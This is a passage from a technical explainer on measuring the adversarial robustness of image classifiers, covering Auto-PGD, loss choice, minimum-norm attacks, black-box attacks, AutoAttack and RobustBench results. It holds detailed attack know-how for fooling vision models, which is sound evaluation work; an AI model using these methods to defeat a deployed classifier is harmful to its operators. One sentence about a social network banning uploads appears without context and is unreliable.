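1. It starts with a step size η of 2ε, the full width of the permitted range.
2. Each update combines a new gradient step with some of the previous movement, which optimisation researchers call momentum. If $z$ is the point that an ordinary projected step would reach, the next point is $P\left(x^{(k)} + 0.75\,(z - x^{(k)}) + 0.25\,(x^{(k)} - x^{(k-1)})\right)$.
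3. At fixed checkpoints, it halves η if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. It also halves η if the best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint and η did not change there.
4. After halving η, it continues from the point with the highest loss so far.

In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints come at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At the first checkpoint, the attack halves the step size η if 16 or fewer of the 22 steps raised the loss. The long first stretch lets the attack explore with large steps, and the later checkpoints let it settle into the best region. The evaluator chooses only the number of steps.

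Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 defended models. Depending on the loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 to 37 models. Most of the exceptions were models whose defences made gradients misleading, where PGD did best with the extreme step size of 2ε. The table gives average robust accuracy over all the models, with the version of PGD that most often did best:

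| Loss | PGD with momentum, step ε/4 | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Difference of logits | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| Difference-of-logits ratio | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Better control of the step size lowered the average by 0.8 to 1.9 points. Replacing cross-entropy lowered it by 4.4 to 5.5 points.

### Why the loss matters

Write $z_i$ for the logits and $p_i$ for the softmax probabilities. The input gradient of the cross-entropy is

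$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{k \neq y} p_k\,\nabla_x z_k \;-\; (1-p_y)\,\nabla_x z_y .$$

Suppose there are two classes, and the correct one has logit 30 and the other has logit 0. The wrong class then has probability $1/(1+e^{30})$, or about $9.4 \times 10^{-14}$, and the gradient is that number times $\nabla_x z_{\text{wrong}} - \nabla_x z_y$. With exact arithmetic, the gradient's small size wouldn't affect PGD under ℓ∞, which uses only the signs. But the largest 32-bit floating-point number below 1 is about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ less than 1, so the computer rounds $p_y$ to 1 and the $\nabla_x z_y$ term disappears. The remaining term pushes the wrong logit up, but nothing pushes the correct one down. Once the gap between the logits is a little over 100, the probability of the wrong class also rounds to 0. The whole gradient is then zero, so the attack doesn't move, and the evaluator may count the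 image as robust.

In defensive distillation, the defender trains the network with its logits divided by a constant, such as 100, and then uses it without the division. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the resulting logits added up to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network. With logits this large, the gradients of the cross-entropy rounded to zero, so several earlier attacks could not take a first step.

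Dividing all of a network's logits by the same positive number changes none of its predictions, so it can't change its robustness. Croce and Hein tried this on a defended CIFAR-10 network. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. After they divided the logits, the same attack fooled the network on many more images.

A difference of logits avoids the problem. The loss $\max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y$ is positive when the model misclassifies the image, and its gradient is $\nabla_x z_j - \nabla_x z_y$, where $j$ is the leading wrong class, however far apart the logits are. Its value still grows with the scale of the logits, and Croce and Hein warn that an extreme rescaling could mislead attacks that use it. They therefore divide by a second difference to get the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR):

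$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\max_{k \neq y} z_k - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Take three classes, with the correct one first, and multiply all the logits by ten:

| Logits | Cross-entropy | Difference of logits | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 0, −7 | 0.049 | −3 | −3/10 = −0.3 |
| 30, 0, −70 | 9.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ | −30 | −30/100 = −0.3 |

The factor of ten cancels, as would any constant added to all three logits. Croce and Hein found that, on individual models, the plain difference did up to 21% worse than DLR and at most 5% better.

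Cross-entropy has another weakness: it rises whenever the correct class loses probability, even if no wrong class overtakes it. In *SDM*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compare two altered versions of one image. In the first, the correct class had 30% and its nearest rival 20%, so the label did not change, and the cross-entropy was 1.196. In the second, the correct class had 35% but one wrong class had 57%, so the attack succeeded even though the cross-entropy was lower, at 1.057. They found that PGD failed in this way on 1.5% to 3% of inputs.

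Liu and colleagues' attack, SDM, first lowers the correct class's probability, then the second-largest probability, the third-largest and so on, so that more of the total goes to one wrong class. Against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 8/255, SDM succeeded on 58.8% of images, Auto-PGD on 57.3% and PGD on 56.6%. On a network trained with MART, a variant of adversarial training, the figures were 54.4%, 49.4% and 48.5%. But Carlini and Wagner's attack, which also avoids cross-entropy, reached 53.7% on the MART network when adapted to the same budget, so most of SDM's lead over Auto-PGD may come from avoiding cross-entropy. Auto-PGD is slightly ahead in their CIFAR-10 results at budgets of 16/255 and above, although Liu and colleagues write that SDM wins at every budget.

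### Carlini and Wagner's penalty

Carlini and Wagner turned the smallest-change problem into one without a constraint on the prediction. In its untargeted form, the ℓ2 attack minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\!\left(z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i,\; 0\right),$$

with the logits taken at $x + \delta$. The second term is a penalty that lasts until the label changes. To keep pixel values valid, the attack sets $x + \delta = \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w) + 1)$, which always lies between 0 and 1, and searches over $w$.

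The result depends on the constant $c$. If it is too small, the optimisation gains more from shrinking δ than from changing the label, and the attack fails. If it is too large, the attack gives little weight to the size of δ and ends up farther from the original image than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore use a modified binary search to look for the smallest $c$ that works, rerunning the whole optimisation for each value. The pseudo-code in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the guide to a software library, keeps the successful image closest to the original across all the values of $c$ tried.

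No single value of $c$, chosen in advance, works well for all images. Rony and colleagues found that on handwritten digits the best value ranged from $2^{-11}$ to $2^{5}$, a factor of about 65,000. The choice of loss also matters. Carlini and Wagner tried seven losses and found that the average distance varied by a factor of three, with cross-entropy the worst. The gradient of cross-entropy averaged about $2^{-20}$ at the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial example, so a $c$ large enough to start the search was about half a million times too large by the end.

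The attack finds adversarial examples that are close to the original input in ℓ2 distance, but it is slow, taking more than 35 hours on 1,000 ImageNet images in Rony and colleagues' tests. It also has many settings. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) lists the step size, the number of search rounds, the iterations per round, the initial value of $c$, and a confidence margin by which the wrong class must win. A margin above zero is useful to an attacker who wants a confident error, but an evaluator measuring distance should set the margin to zero.

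The same formula works badly for ℓ∞ because the norm penalises only the largest entry of δ. Gradient descent lowers that entry while another grows, then lowers the second while the first grows again. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every entry above a threshold, and lower the threshold by 10% each time all entries fall below it.

### DeepFool and FAB

DeepFool applies the exact formula for linear classifiers again and again. At the current point $x_i$, it replaces each logit with its linear approximation. For every wrong class $k$, it estimates the distance to the boundary as

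$$\frac{|f_k(x_i) - f_y(x_i)|}{\|\nabla f_k(x_i) - \nabla f_y(x_i)\|_2},$$

steps to the nearest of these estimated boundaries, and repeats until the label changes. At the end it lengthens the total change by 2% to make sure of crossing.

DeepFool can overshoot the boundary, as a one-dimensional example shows. Let the score be $s(x) = 4 - x^2$, positive for the correct class, and start at $x = 1$. The nearest boundary is at $x = 2$, a distance of 1. The starting score is 3 and the slope is −2, so the linear estimate puts the boundary 1.5 away, at $x = 2.5$. The score there is −2.25, so the label has changed and DeepFool stops, having moved 50% farther than necessary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say that the method is greedy and is not guaranteed to find the smallest change.

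DeepFool is useful for a quick, rough estimate on an undefended network, but it can greatly overestimate the robust accuracy of a defended one. Rony and colleagues ran three attacks on Mądry and colleagues' digit network and measured its robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 1.5. It was 93.1% under DeepFool, 73.0% under Carlini and Wagner's attack, and 69.9% under their own attack. Using the most successful attack on each image lowered it to 67.3%.

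The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) also approximates the boundary linearly, but it continues after the first crossing, moving along the boundary toward the point closest to the original image. It needs no penalty constant and works for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Each step is slow because FAB has to solve a small optimisation problem and compute a gradient for every class. On three CIFAR-10 networks, FAB took more than three times as long per query as the newer attack that Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*. A targeted version limits the computation by aiming at a few wrong classes in turn. FAB is most useful alongside PGD because it searches differently and may succeed where PGD fails. The standard test suite AutoAttack includes it for that reason.

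### DDN and FMN

Rony and colleagues' attack, Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), combines PGD's steps with a radius that changes. At each iteration it does the following:

1. It takes a step along the loss gradient, after rescaling the gradient to a fixed length.
2. It multiplies the radius ε by $1-\gamma$ if the current image is adversarial, and by $1+\gamma$ if not.
3. It rescales δ to exactly the new radius and clips the pixel values to the valid range.

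In the one-dimensional example, the search starts at DeepFool's distance of 1.5, with γ set to 0.2. The radius shrinks to 1.2, which still succeeds, and then to 0.96, which fails. It grows to 1.152, shrinks to 0.922, grows to 1.106, and so on. Each pair of moves multiplies the radius by $1 - \gamma^2$, or 0.96, so the successful radii fall toward 1. The tenth radius is 1.019 and succeeds, but the eleventh is 0.815 and fails. If the program stopped there and returned only its last point, the evaluator would record a failure, although the attack had found an adversarial example within 2% of the true distance.

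DDN needs no search over a constant, which makes it much faster than Carlini and Wagner's attack. On handwritten digits, it came within 5% of that attack's average distance with 100 gradient computations instead of about 54,000. On CIFAR-10, 100 gradient computations were enough to beat Carlini and Wagner's attack. For the 1,000 ImageNet images, DDN took less than ten minutes.

DDN works only for ℓ2. The Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN), by Pintor and colleagues, extends the idea to ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞. It projects δ into the ball instead of always stretching it to the edge, which leaves the search freer to explore, and it uses the difference of logits as its loss. Until it finds an adversarial example, FMN sets the radius with the dual-norm formula:

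$$\varepsilon = \|\delta\|_p + \frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{\|\nabla_x (z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i)\|_q} .$$

After that, it shrinks and grows the radius as DDN does. Whenever the current image is adversarial, it also caps the new radius at the size of the smallest successful change so far. Both γ and the step size decrease during the run to dampen the swings.

FMN had its clearest advantage in ℓ1. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, its median ℓ1 distance was 3.04, compared with 4.79 for FAB. In ℓ∞ the two were nearly equal. FMN also did well against PGD at fixed budgets; on an undefended ImageNet network, with 1,000 queries each, it succeeded on 38.4% of images under ℓ1, compared with 31.4% for PGD. Pintor and colleagues add that FMN has more trouble with robust models whose gradients are noisy or flat.

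### Sparse changes and σ-zero

Under an ℓ0 limit, an attacker may change only a few pixels, but by any amount. The number of changed pixels has no useful gradient, since slightly adjusting a changed pixel leaves the count the same. Carlini and Wagner worked around this by running their ℓ2 attack repeatedly and freezing the pixel that contributed least each time, until the attack failed. FMN keeps only the largest entries of the perturbation δ.

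σ-zero, an attack from 2024, replaces the count with a smooth approximation:

$$\sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2 + \sigma} .$$

With σ = 0.001, an entry of 0.5 adds 0.996 to the sum and an entry of 0.01 adds 0.09, so the sum approximates a count of the large changes but has a gradient. The attack minimises this sum together with a difference of logits. After each step, it sets entries below a threshold to zero. It raises the threshold while the image is misclassified and lowers it otherwise, much as DDN adjusts its radius.

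### Which methods lead in 2026

When Cinà and colleagues compared attacks in 2024, σ-zero ranked first in ℓ0 and DDN ranked first in ℓ2, while versions of Auto-PGD ranked first or close to it in ℓ1 and ℓ∞. Nearly all the best attacks set the step size independently of the gradient's length, and every first-placed attack varied its step size during the search.

In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues added APGD_min, which combines Auto-PGD's steps and checkpoints with FMN's changing radius. For each norm, they used an algorithm to divide 12,000 queries per image among seven attacks, according to how much each improved the joint result. Three of the seven (PDGD, PDPGD and Alma) weigh the size of the change against the error, as Carlini and Wagner's attack does, but adjust the weight during a single run.

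| Norm | Queries per image |
|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero 8,500; PDPGD 3,200; FMN 300 |
| ℓ1 | APGD_min 9,000; PDPGD 2,700; FMN 300 |
| ℓ2 | PDGD 6,100; Alma 3,000; APGD_min 2,900 |
| ℓ∞ | APGD_min 7,500; PDPGD 3,500; FMN 1,000 |

These figures measure how much each method adds to the others, not how strong it is alone. DDN, the leading ℓ2 attack of 2024, received no queries, probably because the other three methods together found changes as small as DDN's on most images. The pool did not include FAB, SDM or the Carlini-Wagner attack.

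For someone choosing an attack, the main options are:

| Attack | Problem | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Fixed budget | A quick check of the code, not a measurement |
| PGD | Fixed budget | Unusual defences, because it is easy to modify |
| Auto-PGD | Fixed budget | Robust accuracy at one ε, without tuning the step size |
| Carlini–Wagner | Smallest change | Careful ℓ2 distances on a few images |
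| DeepFool | Smallest change | Rough estimates on undefended networks |
| FAB | Smallest change | A second opinion beside PGD |
| DDN | Smallest change | Fast ℓ2 distances |
| FMN | Smallest change | Whole robustness curves in any of the four norms |
| σ-zero | Smallest change | Changes to a few pixels |

### Steps, step size, restarts and target classes

The step size and the number of steps have to be chosen together. In ℓ∞, $k$ steps of size α move a pixel value by at most $k\alpha$, and an attack that starts at one edge of the permitted range may need to cross its full width of 2ε. That takes eight steps with α = ε/4 and 200 with α = ε/100, so 100 steps of the smaller size couldn't cross the range. The number of inputs also matters for attacks that rescale the gradient to an ℓ2 length of 1. A step of that length spread evenly over 3,072 pixel values changes each by only 0.018, and Pintor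 and colleagues had to start FMN with step sizes of 10 to 1,000 in ℓ∞.

The best settings can differ between images. On Mądry and colleagues' digit network, FMN had to change a median of 33 pixels when Pintor and colleagues used the same settings for every image, but only 9 when they kept the best of several settings for each image. *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization* (2023) and its successor, *HO-FMN* (2024), also tune FMN's loss, optimiser and step-size schedule. Tuning on the test images is legitimate when measuring a model's robustness, because every adversarial example found is genuine. A comparison between attacks has to include the computation used for tuning.

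An attack with a fixed amount of computation can use it for more restarts or for longer runs. In Scionis and colleagues' ℓ0 allocation, the first run of σ-zero received 900 queries, restarts 4,400 and runs aimed at particular classes 3,200. The first run could have had 1,000, so the algorithm ranked new starting points as more useful than the last hundred queries. But each run must be long enough to work. Liu and colleagues judged Auto-PGD inadequate at 20 steps or fewer, but they had split those 20 steps among five restarts, and four steps per run leave Auto-PGD almost no time to adapt its step size.

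An untargeted attack usually pursues whichever wrong class is ahead at the moment, even if the boundary with another class is closer. Evaluators can instead aim at several wrong classes in turn and count any misclassification as a success. For this purpose, Croce and Hein replace the leading wrong class in the DLR formula with the target $t$ and adjust the denominator:

$$\frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\right)},$$

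where $z_{(4)}$ is the fourth-largest logit. Croce and Hein use nine targets, which covers every wrong class in CIFAR-10. ImageNet has 999 wrong classes, so Scionis and colleagues choose the nine to which the model gives the most confidence. Nine targets cost nine times as much as one run of the same length.

### Plotting convergence and keeping the best point

Two curves plotted against the number of steps show whether a fixed-budget attack has run long enough. The first is the highest loss reached so far on each image, averaged over all images. The second is the robust accuracy, which is the share of images with no misclassified point so far. Both are needed because cross-entropy can keep rising without causing another error. For a smallest-change attack, Pintor and colleagues plot the median of the smallest successful distances against the number of queries.

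The number of queries an attack needs to converge varies widely between models. In ℓ1, FMN came within 10% of its 1,000-query result after 48 queries on one defended CIFAR-10 network, but needed 631 on a defended digit network. An evaluator who chose a limit of 100 queries based on the first network would have overestimated the robustness of the second.

A flat curve means that more steps with the same settings won't help much, but the attack may not have found the worst case. In Croce and Hein's plots, PGD levelled off at a different loss for each step size, so it's worth plotting curves for several step sizes, loss functions and starting points. Auto-PGD, DDN and FMN need a separate run for each number of steps because their schedules depend on the planned length. A 1,000-step run of Auto-PGD raises the loss more slowly at first than a 100-step run, but ends with a higher loss.

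The evaluator should also keep the best point found during the whole run. Cinà and colleagues found that many implementations return only the last point. For a smallest-change attack, the best point is the closest misclassified image. For a fixed-budget attack, it is any misclassified image within the budget, which may not be the one with the highest loss. In Liu and colleagues' example, a program that kept the image with the higher cross-entropy would have discarded the misclassified one.

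Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, while the attacks work with continuous values, so rounding can undo a very small change. Carlini and Wagner repaired such cases by adjusting one pixel value at a time, and Rony and colleagues included the rounding in every iteration of DDN. If the threat model involves image files, the evaluator should measure the distance and check the label after rounding.

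## Attacks without gradients and standard test suites

Gradient attacks need the model's parameters, and they work only if the gradient leads toward an error. Black-box attacks work without the parameters or a useful gradient, so evaluators use them to simulate an attacker who can only submit inputs and to test models whose gradients may not help an attack.

| Kind of attack | What the attacker sees | Usual way to report results |
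|---|---|---|
| Score-based | The target's scores for all classes, on every query | Success rate at a fixed ε, against the number of queries |
| Label-only | The target's predicted class, on every query | Distance from the original image, against the number of queries |
| Transfer | All of another model, called the substitute | Success rate at a fixed ε on a named target |

### Random search with scores

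An attacker who sees scores could estimate the gradient by changing one pixel value at a time and recording how the scores move. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, that takes about 3,072 queries per gradient step. Many score-based attacks reduce the cost by sampling random directions instead. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, stopped estimating gradients altogether. Their attack proposes a random change, queries the model, and keeps the change if it helps. Under ℓ∞ it works as follows:

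1. It covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, and shifts each colour channel of each stripe by +ε or −ε at random.
2. It picks a square at a random position and, for each colour channel, resets the change inside the square to +ε or −ε at random.
3. It queries the model and computes the correct class's lead, which is its score minus the highest other score. If the lead has shrunk, the attack keeps the new square. Otherwise it restores the old values.
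4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 with smaller and smaller squares until the label changes or the queries run out.

The squares start at 5% of the image's area. In a run of 10,000 queries, the attack halves their area at queries 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000. On an image of 32 by 32 pixels, the squares are 7 pixels wide at first and 1 pixel wide from query 2,000 on. This schedule plays the same role as the shrinking step size in Auto-PGD.

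The attack moves almost every pixel value by the full ε, because successful ℓ∞ changes usually lie at the limit. Squares suit convolutional networks, which scan an image in small square patches. On one ImageNet network, the attack needed 73 queries on average with squares, 93 with other rectangles, and 339 when it changed the same number of pixels scattered over the image. Under ℓ2, the limit applies to the combined size of all pixel changes, so the attack removes the change from one random window to allow a larger change in another.

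With ε = 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries, Square Attack failed on at most 0.3% of images for each of three undefended ImageNet networks, and it averaged 31 to 197 queries, depending on the network. On one network the median was a single query, so the attack's initial stripes alone fooled that network on at least half of the images.

Averages like these cover only the images on which an attack succeeded, which can make a weak attack look efficient. In an ℓ2 test on the Inception v3 network, Square Attack averaged 1,100 queries and SimBA-DCT averaged 651. But SimBA-DCT failed on 35.5% of the images and Square Attack on 7.1%, so Square Attack's average included many harder images. On the images where both attacks and a third one succeeded, Square Attack averaged 352 queries and SimBA-DCT 647. A plot of the success rate against the number of queries avoids this problem, because the success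 rate is calculated over all the images, including the failures.

Random search can beat gradient attacks if it is given enough queries. White-box attacks had lowered the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained digit-recognition network to 93.33%. Andriushchenko and colleagues lowered it to 92.58% with random search, using 50 restarts of up to 20,000 queries each.

### Search with labels only

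If the model returns only a label, the attacker can't tell whether a small change has brought the image closer to an error. Label-only attacks therefore start with an image that the model already gets wrong and move it toward the original. The Boundary Attack, from 2018, does this by trial and error:

1. It starts with an image that the model puts in another class, such as random noise. For a targeted attack, it starts with a picture from the target class.
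2. It takes a small random step sideways, which keeps the distance to the original the same, and then a small step toward the original.
3. If the model still gets the new image wrong, the attack keeps it. Otherwise it goes back.
4. It adjusts both step sizes to how often the steps succeed. Along a flat stretch of the decision boundary, about half of the sideways steps should stay on the wrong side, so the attack shortens them if fewer do.

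The search ends when only tiny steps toward the original still succeed.

HopSkipJump, from 2019, uses its queries to estimate the direction of the boundary:

1. It runs a binary search along the line from the original image to the misclassified one, to find a point $x_t$ on the boundary. Ten queries locate the crossing to within 1/1,024 of the line's length.
2. It probes the model at $B$ points close to $x_t$, each reached by a step of the same small length $r$ in a random direction $u_b$. It records $\phi_b = +1$ if the model gets the probe wrong and $-1$ if not, and averages:

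$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi_b\, u_b .$$

3. It moves from $x_t$ in the direction $\hat{g}$, halving the step until the model gets the new point wrong.
4. It returns to step 1 with the new point.

The average works because the parts of the random directions that run along the boundary tend to cancel, leaving a vector that points across the boundary, as the gradient of the logit difference does.

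Both attacks start from a misclassified image, so their success rate is 100% from the outset unless the distance from the original image is limited. Researchers therefore plot the median distance against the number of queries. To compare a label-only attack with a score-based one, they can count the images for which each attack has found an adversarial example within ε of the original after a given number of queries.

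Andriushchenko and colleagues note that black-box attacks that search for the smallest change need many more queries than attacks with a fixed perturbation budget. In a label-only attack, the model classifies roughly half of the probes near the boundary correctly, so on the social network that bans users at their first forbidden upload, the attacker would soon lose the account. An evaluator who has the model's scores has little reason to ignore them, so label-only attacks are mainly useful when a system hides or rounds its scores.

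### Transfer from a substitute

In a transfer attack, the attacker obtains or trains a substitute network for the same task, runs a white-box attack such as PGD on it, and submits the resulting image to the target. This often works because networks trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes. The attacker may not need to query the target before the real attempt, but query counts leave out the compute needed to train a substitute, which is particularly high for ImageNet.

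The success rate depends on the substitute as well as the attack. Croce and colleagues found that adversarial examples made on robust networks transferred well to other robust networks but poorly to ordinary ones, but *Defense That Attacks* (2025) presents robust models as the better substitutes. To compare two transfer attacks fairly, researchers have to use the same substitutes and targets for both, with images that the targets labelled correctly before the attack.

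They also have to use the same ε, since larger changes generally transfer more often, and the same number of iterations. More iterations don't always help, because once the substitute gets an image wrong, further steps may exploit peculiarities of the substitute that the target doesn't share. Attacks may rank differently after 10 steps than after 100, so a curve of transfer success against steps is more informative than a single figure. Researchers should also choose the settings without querying the target, since trying 20 versions of an image on it and reporting the best uses 20 queries.

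### AutoAttack's four parts

AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if it survives all of them. The order is:

1. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, for 100 steps.
2. Auto-PGD with the targeted difference-of-logits ratio (DLR), for 100 steps toward each of nine wrong classes.
3. The targeted version of FAB, also for 100 steps toward each of nine wrong classes.
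4. Square Attack, with one run of 5,000 queries.

Each attack receives only the images that survived the earlier ones. Croce and colleagues demonstrated this with just the two Auto-PGD attacks, on a defended CIFAR-10 network that labelled 46 of 50 images correctly. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy fooled the network on 19 of the 46, and Auto-PGD with DLR then fooled it on one of the remaining 27. The network still labelled 26 of the 50 images correctly, or 52%, compared with 58% under ordinary PGD. Apart from chance, the order of the attacks affects only the computing time. An image that survives the full suite has gone through 1,000 steps of Auto-PGD, 900 steps of FAB and 5,000 queries of Square Attack.

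Croce and Hein chose attacks that fail in different ways. The table gives the robust accuracy of four networks under each attack separately and under all four attacks together, along with the originally published figure. The network with oversized logits is the one on which PGD improved after Croce and Hein divided the logits by a constant. The k-winners-take-all network passes on only the strongest activations in each layer.

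| Network | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with extra unlabelled images | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 59.53% | 62.5% |
| Oversized logits | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
| k-winners-take-all | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |
| Digit network by Mądry and colleagues | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% | 89.62% |

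On the first network, the Auto-PGD attack with DLR alone lowers accuracy almost as much as all four attacks together. On the k-winners-take-all network, FAB finds no adversarial examples, leaving accuracy at 79.28%, the same as without any attack, and Square Attack lowers accuracy the most. The four attacks together often do a little better than the best single attack because different attacks succeed on different images. Auto-PGD with DLR was the most dependable of the four. It was never more than 12 points behind the best attack on any model tested, whereas each of the other three was at least 59 points behind on some model.

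### More than 50 published defences re-examined

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers, most of them from leading conferences. For 48 of the 49 models without random components, robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models, and more than 30 for 8 of those. One digit classifier's robust accuracy was zero, compared with a reported 64.25%. For the remaining model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points above the published one, which its developers had obtained using 180 restarts of PGD with 200 steps each.

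Some defences add randomness, so the same image can get different labels on different runs. For these, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each Auto-PGD step and judged each Square Attack update by its average effect over 20 passes. They left out FAB because it stops so close to the decision boundary that a small random variation can undo the misclassification. Robust accuracy fell in all nine tests, by more than 10 points in seven of them.

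Some of the papers had tried to follow the published evaluation guidelines. Croce and Hein conclude that guidelines alone aren't enough as long as someone has to tune the attack for each new defence.

### RobustBench's rules

RobustBench turned this kind of retesting into a public ranking. Besides CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at the customary budgets, it covers CIFAR-100, a similar set of pictures in 100 classes, at 8/255 in ℓ∞. Developers have to share the trained model, and the organisers run AutoAttack on it themselves. Croce and colleagues admit only models that meet three conditions:

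- **The gradients are generally not zero.** A model that first rounds its inputs to a few levels has zero gradients almost everywhere. Gradient attacks then fail, and black-box attacks usually do less well than gradient attacks would on an ordinary model.
- **The model gives the same output each time for the same input.** Randomness makes gradient estimates noisy and weakens black-box attacks too. Robust accuracy also needs a different definition if the label can change between runs.
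- **The model does not solve an optimisation problem for each prediction.** Computing a gradient through such a loop is very difficult or very expensive.

Evaluators can attack models of all three excluded kinds, but they have to build a separate attack for each model, which rules out a standard test. Croce and colleagues say most such defences hinder the attack without adding much robustness. They also acknowledge that randomness can be useful and that their rules may bias the ranking.

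AutoAttack can still overestimate the robustness of models that meet the conditions. On the k-winners-take-all network, Square Attack lowered robust accuracy by more than 10 points after the gradient attacks had finished, which suggested that the gradients were unreliable. Croce and colleagues reran Square Attack with 30 restarts, and robust accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points, and RobustBench flags the entry.

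RobustBench also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular model, and ranks entries by the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has found. The RobustBench list for CIFAR-10 shows how much this can matter. Three of its entries add a component to an existing network:

| Added component | Original network | With the component, under AutoAttack | With the component, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
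| MeanSparse, on the 2024 leader | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on a 2023 network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE block | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In all three cases the added component seemed to improve robustness under AutoAttack, but the new model was less robust than the original under a better attack. MeanSparse suppresses small variations in the network's internal features, and the better attack was Auto-PGD with an approximate gradient for that operation. The Neural ODE block computes its output by solving a differential equation, and for this model evaluators added adversarial examples transferred from the original network. RobustBench flagged the Neural ODE model but neither of the MeanSparse models, so the absence of a warning doesn't show that AutoAttack's figure is close to the true robustness.

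### The leading scores in 2026

The table gives the highest entries. Those for CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ come from RobustBench's website as of April 2026, and the rest from the tables that Croce and colleagues publish with their software, as of May 2026.

| Images and budget | Leading model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
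| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | Swin-L trained with MIMIR | 78.62% | 59.68% |

WideResNets are convolutional networks, and Swin-L is a large vision transformer. The CIFAR-10 leader under ℓ∞ was trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. The leader in early 2021 had 66.56% robust accuracy, and the 2018 network by Mądry and colleagues has 44.04%. On ImageNet, the gap between first and second place is 0.12 points, or 6 of the 5,000 test images, so their order could easily be due to chance.

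These are the highest listed scores, which may not be the highest achieved. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 98 robust models in the CIFAR-10 list for ℓ∞, none published after 2024. The lists depend on submissions, and the ImageNet table, for example, has no entry from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024). *VanillaBench* also uses AutoAttack's figures rather than the best known ones, so it names a MeanSparse model as the most robust on CIFAR-10, with 75.28%.

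The ranking gives each robust model's accuracy on unaltered images, but not that of ordinary models. According to Bunzel, the best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet. The leading robust models under ℓ∞ are therefore 5.8 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 12.4 points less accurate on ImageNet. Some of this gap is due to differences in architecture. On average, the 98 CIFAR-10 models are 12.0 points less accurate than the best ordinary classifier, but only 7.6 points less accurate than an ordinary classifier with the same or a similar architecture.

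### Benefits and costs of a fixed suite

With a fixed suite, nobody has to tune an attack, and developers can't make a defence look good by testing it with a weak one. The choice of attack makes a large difference even in recent work. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a robust accuracy of 51.31% for one training method under 50 steps of PGD, and 42.43% under AutoAttack. Comparing that PGD figure with another paper's AutoAttack figure would introduce an error of almost 9 points.

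Using the same attack on every model can still rank models in the wrong order, as AutoAttack did with the MeanSparse models and the networks they were built on. AutoAttack also tests at one fixed perturbation budget, so it can't show where two robustness curves cross.

AutoAttack's compute budget is also fixed. Scionis and colleagues found that it used up to 7,566 queries at the ℓ2 reference budgets. They object that evaluators can't reduce the computation to get a rougher estimate or increase it to get a better one. Their own ensembles are built for a chosen number of queries. Much of AutoAttack's computation may bring no further successes. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), FAB and Square Attack found nothing that Auto-PGD had missed. Those extra runs were still a useful check, because they gave no sign that the gradients were misleading.

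A public test also influences the defences people submit. Suppose a team trains 20 versions of a defence and publishes the one with the highest AutoAttack score. This selects partly for robustness and partly for whatever happens to defeat AutoAttack's four attacks, even if nobody meant to exploit the test. For this reason, RobustBench's maintainers ask for attacks tailored to individual models, and Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences.

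## Finding out whether an attack has failed

When an attack finds no adversarial examples, evaluators can often tell whether the attack is broken, because a broken attack tends to give results that no working attack could. The usual cause is gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are useless to an attacker even though the model still has adversarial examples. Faults in the attack itself, such as stopping too early, also inflate the measured robustness.

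### How gradients become useless
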